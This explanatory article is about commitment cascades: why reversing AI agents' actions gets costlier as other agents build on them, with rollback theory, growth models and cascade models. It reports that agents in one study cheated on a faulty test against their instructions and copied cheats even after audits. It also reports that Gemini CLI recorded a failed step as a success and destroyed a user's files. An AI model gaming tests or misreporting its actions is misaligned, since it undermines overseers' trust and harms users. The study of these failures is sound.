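# Commitment cascades and the growing cost of reversing many agents' actions

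## What does it mean to reverse an agent's action?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions with effects outside itself, such as sending messages, editing a database, placing orders or moving money. Correcting a mistaken action tends to get harder the longer the correction is delayed and the more other agents have acted in the meantime. Computer scientists, economists, psychologists and financial regulators all worked on parts of this problem before AI agents existed, and research on agents now borrows from their work.

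Suppose a pump-repair company's purchasing agent orders 200 seals in the wrong diameter. A logistics agent reads the order confirmation and books a truck. A customer-service agent reads the booking and writes to tell fifty customers that their pumps will be ready on Friday. Then an employee notices that the seals are the wrong size.

The employee can stop all three agents by switching them off. This prevents further orders, bookings and messages, but the existing order, truck booking and fifty emails remain. If the supplier has not yet looked at the order, the employee may be able to undo it by withdrawing it, which would leave everything as it was before. Nobody can undo the emails, because customers have read them. At best, the company can compensate by writing again with an apology and a new date. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without restoring the original state.

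Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can add to what needs fixing. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a set of recommendations OpenAI published in December 2023, gives the example of an agent that shuts down while arranging a meeting for five people, after inviting two of them. Those two now expect a meeting that may never happen. OpenAI suggests that the agent compensate for this by preparing a script in advance that tells the invitees if it has stopped.

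The pump company's agents form a collective, meaning many agents that act on each other's outputs or in the same environment, whether or not they have one owner. Ownership decides who can stop them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, separate systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and both from open environments with no central authority. If the logistics agent belongs to the haulier, the employee can't switch it off and has to ask. (Reid and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for language-model systems that plan, act, observe the result and repeat. The wider sense here also takes in older trading programs, which can do similar damage with no language model at all.)

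What happened to the seals is a small commitment cascade. The phrase has no settled definition in the literature. Here it means a series of actions in which each makes further actions more likely and earlier ones harder to undo. If a hundred agents each independently ordered the wrong seal, the bill would be large, but there would be no cascade, because no order would lead to another or make another harder to cancel. The established term "information cascade" describes something different, in which people or agents copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the field, a small piece of public news can end an information cascade. A commitment cascade can continue after people stop holding the belief that started it. The truck carrying the seals is still on its way, even though everyone at the pump company may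 know by now that they are wrong.

### The parts of reversal cost

Reversal cost is everything someone must spend or give up from now on to correct an action. It includes finding the actions the mistake affected, stopping the agents, undoing what can still be undone, compensating outsiders for the rest, and losing any good work done after the mistake.

Few agent systems keep the records needed to find the decisions that relied on a bad action or record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some mechanism for rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and that count combines three different operations. In most of these systems, an agent that has acted on a bad record has no bounded list of decisions to recheck. The proper length of that list depends on how the actions are linked. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) gives a formula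 for a plan of n actions. If one action, picked at random, breaks, the expected number to recheck is 1 + R/n, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. That number is 1 for fifteen independent actions and 8 for fifteen in strict sequence.

An agent's own record of its actions may not help to reverse them. Vanlightly's blog post *Remediation* (July 2025) describes how Gemini CLI, a command-line agent from Google, tried to create a folder and failed, but recorded that it had succeeded. It then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent had a detailed record of them being in that folder. Vanlightly would not let such an agent attempt the repair.

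Halting agents means losing the useful work they would otherwise have done. That loss can be serious, as in OpenAI's example of an agent that malfunctions while helping in a life-threatening emergency. A narrower halt, such as withdrawing access to payment credentials, interrupts less of this work. Either kind of halt must also reach any sub-agents the first agent has started, or they will continue the work.

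The cost of reversing an action can depend on when the agent reverses it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent that has placed an order and must undo it by getting the item back into its cart. Every step costs 1 unit, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. Before shipping, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3 units. After shipping, it must return the item instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12. These totals assume the item stays available. If it becomes unavailable before the agent can add it, the agent must search again, and this can happen any number of times. The worst-case cost therefore has no upper bound, even though the agent will eventually get the item back into its cart.

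Compensation requires cooperation from people outside the collective, who may have reasons to refuse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard tools for voiding or undoing agents' actions, but expects online merchants to resist because frequent reversals of orders would make demand hard to predict. Checking requests for reversal also takes labour. If an agent operating a robot injures someone, that action cannot be undone.

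Reversing an agent's action can also remove good work that came later. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied an agent's edit to a file, let a later writer change a separate paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed both the agent's edit and the later writer's work. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits fell on the same line, it failed and left the file unchanged. The result was worse in Git, the version-control system that programmers use. After a colleague had added a commit following the agent's, dropping the latest commit removed the colleague's from the branch and left the agent's in place.

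Sunk costs are not on the list. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover, so it has no bearing on whether to correct a mistake or live with it. Say the seals cost €6,000 and the supplier will refund half if the company pays €300 to send them back. The other €3,000 is gone in either case, so the employee has to compare the €3,000 refund with the €300 freight and any trouble the return causes. A cancellation fee that the company would pay only if it cancelled does count. People often let sunk costs sway them anyway, but that tendency does not belong in the calculation.

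### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by what it takes to correct them. They study a single agent whose user changes the instructions mid-task, so that some of what the agent has done no longer fits. This is a narrower case than a mistake spreading through a company, but a correction takes much the same work whether the user has changed their mind or the agent has made a mistake.

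| Class | What correction takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing | Reading a file; querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Creating a file, then deleting it; setting a flag, then clearing it |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves an acceptable state | Sending a correction after an email; cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled financial transaction; deleting unique data with no backup |

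The paper calls actions that change nothing "idempotent", which is a little misleading. Programmers use the word for actions that have the same effect whether they run once or twice, and that includes deleting a file.

Other researchers use much the same scheme. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies the actions of agents that operate graphical interfaces as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, with an extra one for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a human, an outside process or an unbounded amount of effort. Zhai and colleagues point out that their version mirrors sagas, a 1987 database technique that uses compensating steps to handle long transactions that fail partway.

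An action can move into a less reversible class after it is taken, even if the agent does nothing further. Waghmare and Sufi require three things for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The last condition can fail at any moment. For example, an agent can reverse the creation of a file by deleting it, but once someone has read the file and acted on it, deleting it restores only the disk.

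Sorting real tools by reversibility also takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They labeled 333 as having no effect, 115 as irreversible, and the other 88 as somewhere in between. Sufi then reviewed a sample, with an AI system proposing most of the ratings, and settled on labels for 148 tools. Of these labels, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen the result.

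### What better planning cannot fix

Zhai and colleagues put the cost of absorbing a change of instructions into one line:

adaptation cost = compensation + abandoned work

Compensation here includes exact undoing, and abandoned work includes only the agent's own discarded steps. Halting is not included. Finding what to reverse takes almost no effort because the agent has a labelled log of everything it did.

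Zhai and colleagues treat the second term inconsistently. They write that tokens and time already spent are sunk and play no role in rollback decisions, yet they also describe abandoned work as a sunk cost and add it to the total. I think most economists would agree that the sensible reading is to count abandoned steps when the agent would have to redo them or when somebody could still have used them. If the new plan needs the discarded guest list, the agent has to draft it again, so that work counts. A search for indoor venues is worth nothing once the party has moved outdoors, so discarding it adds nothing to the total, however long the search took.

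The central proposition describes what correction requires for each class of action that conflicts with new instructions. If the action changed nothing, correction takes no work. A reversible action has to be undone, which usually takes little effort. A compensable action requires compensation, and no algorithm can avoid this once the action has happened. An irreversible action, such as sending an email that has been delivered, makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full, however good the planner is. Making correction easier requires changing the tools or the workflow, for instance by adding a cancellation function to a booking service or moving the payment to the end of the job.

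The proposition is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definitions. A compensable action has no exact inverse, so the agent must spend resources on some other action to correct it. The proof takes about one line per class. Whether the proposition holds in practice depends entirely on whether someone has labeled each action correctly. It also applies only after the agent has acted. A better planner might have checked the diameter before ordering, leaving nothing to correct.

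The irreversible class includes actions that could be compensated for but only at too great an expense, and the proposition then treats those actions as impossible to correct. This step is loose because what counts as too expensive depends on who is paying, so the line between compensable and irreversible actions changes with the budget. A company that would never spend €50,000 to recall €6,000 worth of seals might do it if the seals were about to go into fire engines.

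The paper also has a corollary about the "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible. If the ratio is 0.75, at least a quarter of the agent's actions should cause some unavoidable loss. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that searches forty times and makes one payment has very little to compensate, whatever other tools it has.

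### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

How much work is discarded does depend on the method. Zhai and colleagues propose reading the log from the beginning, stopping at the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and rolling back to just before it. The agent undoes or compensates for everything after that point and plans again from there. Rolling back less would leave the conflict in place, while going further back would discard more work and require more compensation for no benefit. The argument depends on the assumptions that going further back never reduces the work discarded or the compensation needed, and that reading and drafting never create a conflict by themselves.

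Under those assumptions, the rule is optimal, but only among methods that cut the log at one point and drop everything after it. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong seals at step 9 and the right gaskets at step 10, the rule cancels both orders, even though cancelling only the seals would be cheaper.

To test the rule, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, which has three tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The language model DeepSeek-V3 did the tasks with simulated tools in 1,008 runs, and a separate instance of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5. The rule wasted 0.78 steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart, which compensates for everything first. It also needed fewer calls to undo or compensate, 0.78 compared with 3.44. Quality was about the same, at 3.07 for the rule and 3.17 for the restart.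 Carrying on under the new instructions without correcting anything scored 2.78, and ignoring the change scored 1.99. Neither the rule nor the restart matched an agent that had the new instructions from the start, which scored 3.79.

The figure of 14.6 depends heavily on the set-up. Each change of instructions came right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so there was rarely more than one step to discard. The detection delay, the time between the first mistaken action and the moment someone starts to correct it, was close to zero. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate test that used a mock program in place of the language model. When the change came just after the first compensable or irreversible action, the rule wasted 0.49 steps and the restart wasted 5.33. When it came after all such actions, the rule wasted 2.10 steps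 and the restart 7.67, so the rule's advantage shrank from about elevenfold to less than fourfold.

The rule also used more computation than the restart, at 136,800 tokens per run compared with 116,600 (tokens are the chunks of text that a language model processes). It needs an agent that can replan competently. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, quality under the rule was 2.07, no better than the 2.08 for ignoring the change.

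A larger limitation is that StreamBench has only one agent, and nobody else reacts to what it does. Simulated guests do not rearrange their week around an invitation, and a correction takes one call no matter how many people have acted on the original message. At the pump company, applying the rule would mean finding the order in the purchasing agent's log and cancelling it, but the truck would still arrive because its booking is in another agent's log. Reaching that booking requires rollback propagation, in which undoing one agent's work forces others that used it to undo theirs.

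## Why does reversal cost more once other agents have built on the action?

Computer scientists studied rollback propagation long before anyone built AI agents, because networks of computers crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers long-running jobs, such as scientific computing, in which many programs work on one task and send each other messages. Each running program, or "process", periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage that survives a crash. After a crash, the process loads its latest checkpoint and carries on, having lost only the work it did since.

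Restoring a checkpoint is enough for a process working alone, but not always for one that exchanges messages with others. Suppose the pump company's purchasing agent saves a checkpoint at 11:00, tells the logistics agent at 11:30 that the seals will be ready for collection at three, and crashes at noon. Once restored to its 11:00 state, it has no record of sending that message, but the logistics agent still has the message and has planned a collection around it. Elnozahy and colleagues call this combination of states inconsistent. The message is recorded as received but not as sent, which can't happen in a system that runs without faults. The logistics agent therefore also has to return to a checkpoint from before 11:30.

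Rollback spreads from senders to receivers, but not from receivers to senders. If the logistics agent alone had crashed and rolled back, the purchasing agent would have a record of sending a message that the logistics agent had no record of receiving. That is consistent, because the same is true of any message still in transit. Someone may have to deliver the message again, but the purchasing agent doesn't have to roll back. When an agent whose output many others have read rolls back, however, many others have to roll back too.

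### The domino effect

An agent that returns to a checkpoint may have sent messages since then, and cancelling those messages sends more agents back. The survey illustrates this with three processes that save checkpoints at different times, which we can replace with the pump company's agents. All three save at 9:00. The purchasing agent saves again at 9:45 and 11:00, the customer-service agent at 10:15, and the logistics agent at 10:45. The agents exchange six messages during the morning, and the purchasing agent crashes at noon.

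| Agent that goes back | Checkpoint it returns to | Message this cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 11:00 | 11:30, to logistics |
| Logistics | 10:45 | 11:15, to customer service |
| Customer service | 10:15 | 10:30, to purchasing |
| Purchasing | 9:45 | 10:00, to logistics |
| Logistics | 9:00 | 9:30, to customer service |
| Customer service | 9:00 | 9:15, to purchasing |
| Purchasing | 9:00 | None |

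The damage becomes serious in the third row. At 10:30 the customer-service agent told the purchasing agent how many customers were waiting, and the 11:00 checkpoint includes that number, so the purchasing agent can no longer use it and has to go back a second time. By the end, all three agents are back at 9:00 and the four later checkpoints are useless. Through this domino effect, a crash that should have erased one hour of one agent's work has erased three hours of work for each of three agents.

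The recovery line is the most recent set of mutually consistent checkpoints, one from each process. Here it is at 9:00. If all three agents had saved together at 11:00, the recovery line would have been at 11:00, and they would have lost three hours of work in total instead of nine. Each process has to record which of the other processes' work it received messages from so that the line can be found. After a crash, the recovery program marks the lost work and everything that depended on it, directly or indirectly. The recovery line consists of each process's last unmarked checkpoint.

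This method assumes that everything a process does after receiving a message depends on that message, which is often too pessimistic. The logistics agent, for example, may have spent the afternoon on an unrelated delivery. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much later work depends on a change, using records of real coding sessions in which users sent new messages while an agent was working. Of 30 sampled messages, 20 were genuine revisions. Ten of these mainly required redoing everything after the point of conflict, three affected a whole chain or workflow, six seemed to leave some later work untouched, and one came too late for stopping the agent to help. The sample was small and chosen to identify types of revision, so it does not show how common each type is. In tests on two agent applications, redoing only the dependent work took 31–44% fewer model calls than redoing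 everything after the earliest conflict.

### Cash that the machine has already dispensed

Rollback works only inside the system. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has given to a customer. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything that can't be rolled back the outside world. Before a system sends output there, it has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, and solving it delays the output. If processes coordinate their checkpoints, all of them have to save before the cash machine can pay out.

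Reversal gets harder as rollback spreads, because each additional agent that has to be rolled back may have sent outputs that rollback cannot retrieve. For example, restoring a customer-service agent to its 9:00 state erases its memory of the fifty emails it has sent since then but does not retrieve them, so the agent may send them again.

Changing the order of saving and acting doesn't solve this. If an agent saves its state and then makes a payment, it will pay again when restored from that save. If it pays first, a crash before the save leaves no record of the payment. Programmers usually deal with this by giving each payment a reference number. A program that retries the payment sends the same number, and the bank ignores the duplicate.

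*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard on a coding agent running the language model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. In all ten runs in which the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before a payment, it paid twice, because it made up a new reference number and the bank treated the second request as a new payment. In ten runs without a restore, it never paid twice. The researchers placed the checkpoint where it would do the most harm, so the result shows that the safeguard can fail completely, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

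### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

Some recovery methods avoid the domino effect by replaying events. They assume that a process in a given state always does the same thing until an unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message. If the system logs those events, a crashed process can repeat its steps exactly and return to the state it was in before the crash. A language model can break this assumption by writing different words from the same input. Zheng and colleagues point out that this happens even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding in graphics chips. Developers can solve this by also logging the model's words and feeding them back. This helps after a crash but can't correct a mistake, because an exact replay would order the wrong seals again.

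The survey also assumes that a process stops when it fails. But an agent that orders the wrong seals keeps working and saving checkpoints that contain the mistake. If the purchasing agent had entered the wrong diameter at 9:50, even a coordinated checkpoint at 11:00 would have been useless. Agents can restart from the latest checkpoint after a crash, but after a mistake they have to return to the last checkpoint before it, so the later the mistake is detected, the further back they go.

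Another assumption is that the number of processes stays fixed, but AI agents can start other agents while they run. An agent that did not exist at the checkpoint has no earlier state to return to. This may not matter much in practice yet. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 8,058 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. When an agent started others, it started exactly one about three-quarters of the time and 1.49 on average. None of the agents started this way went on to start others.

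Solving the output commit problem also requires knowing which actions affect the outside world. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a production software-delivery platform whose agents write files, fill databases, publish events and install packages. The agents generate these operations while they run, so the developers can't list them when writing the code and have no place in it to attach a reference number in advance.

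Finally, in the survey, a process saves its whole state, but most agent products save only part of theirs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, treat an agent's conversation, files, tools and sub-agents as separate processes, and a checkpoint may cover only some of them. A restore can therefore leave old files alongside a newer conversation, and it doesn't change the outside world. In one of their examples, an agent removes malware from a code repository, scans the repository and records a pass. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the infected code as clean. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and found that failures of this general kind were common, though their form depended on what the checkpoints covered.

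### A growth model, for illustration

Rollback theory explains which agents have to roll back, but not how quickly their number grows while the mistake goes unnoticed. The model below illustrates this growth with invented numbers.

Suppose a wrong entry in a parts catalogue has led agents to take N = 100 mistaken actions. If no action leads to another, the number grows only because agents keep reading the catalogue, say by 50 an hour. After a delay of D hours, there are 100 + 50D mistaken actions, so the work of reversing them grows linearly with the delay.

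Now suppose that agents also act on each other's results. Each affected action leads to b new ones per hour, and agents reuse those at the same rate. The number affected is then

N·e^(bD)

where e is about 2.718. If b = 0.5, each affected action leads to a new one every two hours on average. With 100 actions at the start, this also begins at 50 new actions an hour.

Suppose 10% of the actions need compensation at $50 each, and 1% are irreversible and cause a loss of $5,000 each. The other 89% cost nothing to undo. The average cost is $55 per action.

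| Delay | Affected, no dependence | Affected, b = 0.5 | Cost, no dependence | Cost, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 | 100 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 2 hours | 200 | 272 | $11,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 hours | 300 | 739 | $16,500 | $41,000 |
| 8 hours | 500 | 5,460 | $27,500 | $300,000 |

After two hours, dependence has made only a modest difference. After eight, it has made the mistake about eleven times as expensive. The cost of dealing with any single action has not changed, so all of the growth comes from the number of actions. About 91% of the total comes from the 1% of actions that are irreversible. (Strictly speaking, their $5,000 losses are damage that remains after correction, since nobody can reverse these actions.)

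Delay affects the cost of reversal more than the size of the original mistake does. Starting with 50 mistaken actions instead of 100 would halve the cost at eight hours, while noticing the mistake after four hours instead of eight would cut it by 86%.

Dependence alone does not produce exponential growth. If fifteen agents work in strict sequence, each using the result of the one before, a mistake spreads one action at a time. Growth is exponential only if agents keep building on the old affected actions as well as the new ones. This can happen with records in a shared database or code that many programs import.

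The chance that the mistake has caused at least one irreversible action rises with the number of affected actions, n. If each has probability x of being irreversible, independently of the others, that chance is

1 − (1 − x)^n

If each action independently has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 10% for ten actions, 50% for 69 and 63% for a hundred. It is 93% for the 272 actions after two hours and practically 100% for the 5,460 after eight hours. Making irreversible actions ten times rarer reduces the chance at two hours to 24%, but at eight hours it is still 99.6%.

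Real actions are unlikely to be independent. Agents that do the same job tend to call the same tools, so a mistake may cause no irreversible actions or a great many. For the same average number of irreversible actions, this lowers the chance of at least one but makes the worst cases worse.

### What is a realistic value for b?

No published study seems to have measured b for agents acting in the outside world. The nearest figures come from experiments on how errors spread. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six common frameworks for building collectives by placing a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some set-ups where an agent was assigned to review the others' work.

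Xie and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of this spread. In each round of messages, an agent that relies on an error passes it to a given reader with probability β, and an agent drops the error with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

β·ρ(A) > δ

where A is a table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the links reinforce each other. (In a strict one-way chain ρ(A) is zero, which fits the point that a chain spreads a mistake one step at a time.) The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 for decentralised groups to 0.92 for layered ones, and δ was never above 0.025. In these experiments, then, agents readily picked up the error and almost never dropped it.

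Even so, β can't simply stand in for b. β is a probability per round and per reader, and a round has no fixed length. It also concerns agents that rely on a claim, while b counts actions that somebody may have to reverse. Xie and colleagues found that when an error was corrected at step 2, 4 or 6, the agents had already produced 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work containing it. That growth is roughly in line with the delay, but it is weak evidence about cost, because the amount of work produced before a correction would be expected to rise with time.

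*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of the growth rate. In its largest experiment, networks of 256 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

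Growth from 11% to 30% in three rounds is about 40% per round. In the model, this gives b = 0.33 if a round takes an hour, and b = 5 if it takes four minutes. Some of the growth may have had other causes, since Vaid found that seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat. The choice of AI model matters even more. The networks used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat 84 times and never copied it, which would put b at about zero.

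Correcting the original mistake does not necessarily stop it from spreading. Vaid showed agents a cheat that the team's records listed as accepted, and 96% copied it. When the records also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in simulated groups of 30 agents running small language models. They introduced agents that never gave up a claim about the next day's weather, adding more until the whole group accepted it. The group still believed the claim after they gradually removed this pressure. These agents could only accept or reject a sentence, so agents with access to evidence might recover more easily.

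Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three language models revise an answer in turn and scored how much of it lacked factual support. The score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models removed some correct content along with the unsupported claims. An agent asked to improve a text has more reason to question it than a logistics agent has to check whether the seals in a confirmed order are the right size.

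How often agents reuse each other's work varies widely. *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents share a code repository and record which earlier contributions they used. When the agents reconstructed computer programs, they later built on 94.7% of all contributions, and the chosen solution depended directly or indirectly on 82–93%. A fault in a randomly chosen contribution would therefore usually be in the final program's history, although a later agent might have fixed it. Reuse can also come late. In a separate research task, one agent picked up another's failed idea 49.5 hours after the attempt, and a version of it went into the final design.

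GitSwarm exists to encourage reuse, so its figures are probably near the top of the range. EvoMap, a public network where agents share instructions for solving problems, is at the other extreme. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1.5 million shared items and found that agents had never reused 98% of them. The rest averaged between about 250 and 650 downloads each, depending on whether they addressed unusual or common tasks. The average across all items is roughly 5 to 13 downloads, but hardly any item is close to it. A mistake in a popular item could therefore reach hundreds of agents, although in most items it would affect nobody else.

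An agent's position also matters. In one framework that Xie and colleagues tested, an error that started with the supervising agent reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of them. A single value of b for a whole collective doesn't capture these differences.

Small errors in b also cause very large errors in the forecast. With a delay of eight hours, b = 0.25 gives 739 affected actions and b = 1 gives about 298,000. I would use the formula to think about why delay makes reversal harder, but not to estimate how much work it will take to reverse a particular incident.

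### What bends the curve

A collective's effects can't keep growing exponentially, because it runs out of things to affect. Suppose the catalogue error could reach only 2,000 of the pump company's orders, and growth slows as fewer remain. The logistic curve, the standard formula for this kind of growth, gives 250 affected orders after two hours and 1,484 after eight, compared with 272 and 5,460 without the limit. The two curves are nearly the same at first, so you can't tell from early figures in an incident where the growth will stop.

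An error quickly spreads through a small collective. In the decentralised frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, it had reached nearly all the agents by the third step. The cost of reversal keeps rising even after every agent relies on the error, because the agents continue to act on it and the number of affected actions grows at a steady rate.

Deadlines can make the cost of reversal jump. If a supplier lets customers cancel for free until 5 p.m. and charges $50 after that, cancelling 739 orders costs nothing at 4:59 and about $37,000 at 5:01, even though the agents have done nothing in between. The equivalent deadline for payments and trades is finality, after which the system's rules no longer allow them to be cancelled. When orders share a deadline, the cost jumps all at once, but if each order has its own 24-hour limit, the cost rises more smoothly as the deadlines pass one by one.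 An extra hour of delay can therefore be almost free or extremely expensive, depending on which deadlines fall within it.

Mistakes with a shared cause do more damage but can be easier to repair. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents questions that required combining facts from several documents, and inserted errors into the material. An error given to every agent lowered the share of correct answers by 16–27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2–4 points. The other agents can often compensate when one agent is misinformed, but not when they have all read the same wrong fact.

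Repair is easier in such cases because there may be only one thing to fix. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled some of the agents' functions, which reduced accuracy to 0.17, and then restored the instructions of at most one agent. When they chose that agent by tracing errors back to their source, accuracy rose to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32. This repaired the agents' future answers without having to undo anything they had already done.

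Some past actions are also easier to correct in bulk. If a catalogue error gave 1,484 orders the same wrong diameter, one database query may find them all, and the company can negotiate one return with the supplier instead of 1,484. If the same number of orders had unrelated errors, somebody would have to examine each one. Bulk correction saves less work for people outside the company. The customer-service agent can send a corrected date to all fifty customers with about as much effort as writing a single email, but every customer who arranged Friday around the repair still has to rearrange it.

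## How do many separate choices become one commitment?

The pump company's logistics agent booked a truck because the purchasing agent had placed an order. Agents can also become committed to the same mistake when each makes its own choice and none does work for another. Suppose a hundred repair firms let purchasing agents pick a supplier of seals, and within a week all hundred have picked the same poor one. Each agent may have taken the earlier orders as a sign of quality. Or the supplier may have become more useful as it gained customers, because more hauliers began calling at its warehouse. An agent that was only copying will switch once it sees good evidence that the seals are poor, but one that needs the hauliers may stay even if it accepts that evidence.

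### Copying earlier choices

Copying can be sensible for each agent and still lead the whole group to the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this with a model of people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and has one private piece of evidence, called a signal. All signals are equally reliable, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

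Suppose the seals are equally likely to be good or bad, and each purchasing agent has a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. The first agent follows its test result. The second agent can work out that result from the first agent's choice. If its own result is the same, it makes the same choice. If not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.

| First two choices | Probability |
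|---|---|
| Both right | 5/9 |
| Both wrong | 2/9 |
| One of each | 2/9 |

When the first two agents make the same choice, the odds that they are right are 5 to 2. If the third agent's test points the other way, the odds halve to 5 to 4, which still favours copying. The third agent therefore copies the first two regardless of its own test result. Its choice gives the fourth agent no new information, so the fourth copies for the same reason, as does every agent after it, in what is called an information cascade. When the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel out and the third decides as if it were the first.

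The group therefore settles on the wrong choice with probability 2/7, or about 29%, however many agents join the queue. One agent acting alone would be wrong 33% of the time. Three agents that tested separately and then voted would be wrong 26% of the time, and a hundred would be wrong less than once in a thousand votes. The agents in the queue together have the evidence to choose correctly, but almost all of it stays private.

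The chance of a wrong cascade depends on what undecided agents do. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) assumes they follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin, so a cascade starts only when one option is two choices ahead. With the same tests, the chance is then 1/5.

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives a more extreme example. A hundred diners are choosing between two restaurants, and all of them know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels out the first, which leaves only A's slight initial advantage, so the second diner goes to A too. Everyone else does the same. If the second diner had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and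 so would everyone after that.

Banerjee calls the harm that the second diner does to the rest of the queue a "herd externality". People who do not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. This is hard to arrange for diners, but a company can easily hide earlier orders from its software agents. If eleven purchasing agents chose without seeing each other's orders, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time.

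The order of choices also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows, and the group does no better than that one person. Everyone after the second person is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second then follows their own signal and reveals it through their choice. This suggests that in a group of strong and weak AI models, the strongest should choose late, when it can still overrule the others.

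### What new evidence can change

Information cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. After a thousand agents have ordered the same seals, the odds that the seals are good are still only 5 to 2, since the last 998 orders added no information. If a trade magazine then publishes a test that finds the seals poor, and the test is slightly less reliable than any one agent's, the odds fall to a little over 5 to 4. These odds still favor the seals being good, but an agent whose own test was also bad now has reason to refuse, so agents start using their own evidence again.

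A few such reports make a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right three times in four, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

They also cite a possible real case from a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. Hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old kind, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid corn tasted worse.

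The growers could switch back easily because they chose seed again each year. In the model, each person chooses only once, so a magazine test published after the thousandth order can change the next person's choice but leaves a thousand orders to reverse. The cost of reversing them has grown with every order, even though confidence in the seals has not grown since the second order. A grower with a ten-year contract for hybrid seed might have kept planting it despite disliking the taste just as much.

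### Choices that pay more as others make them

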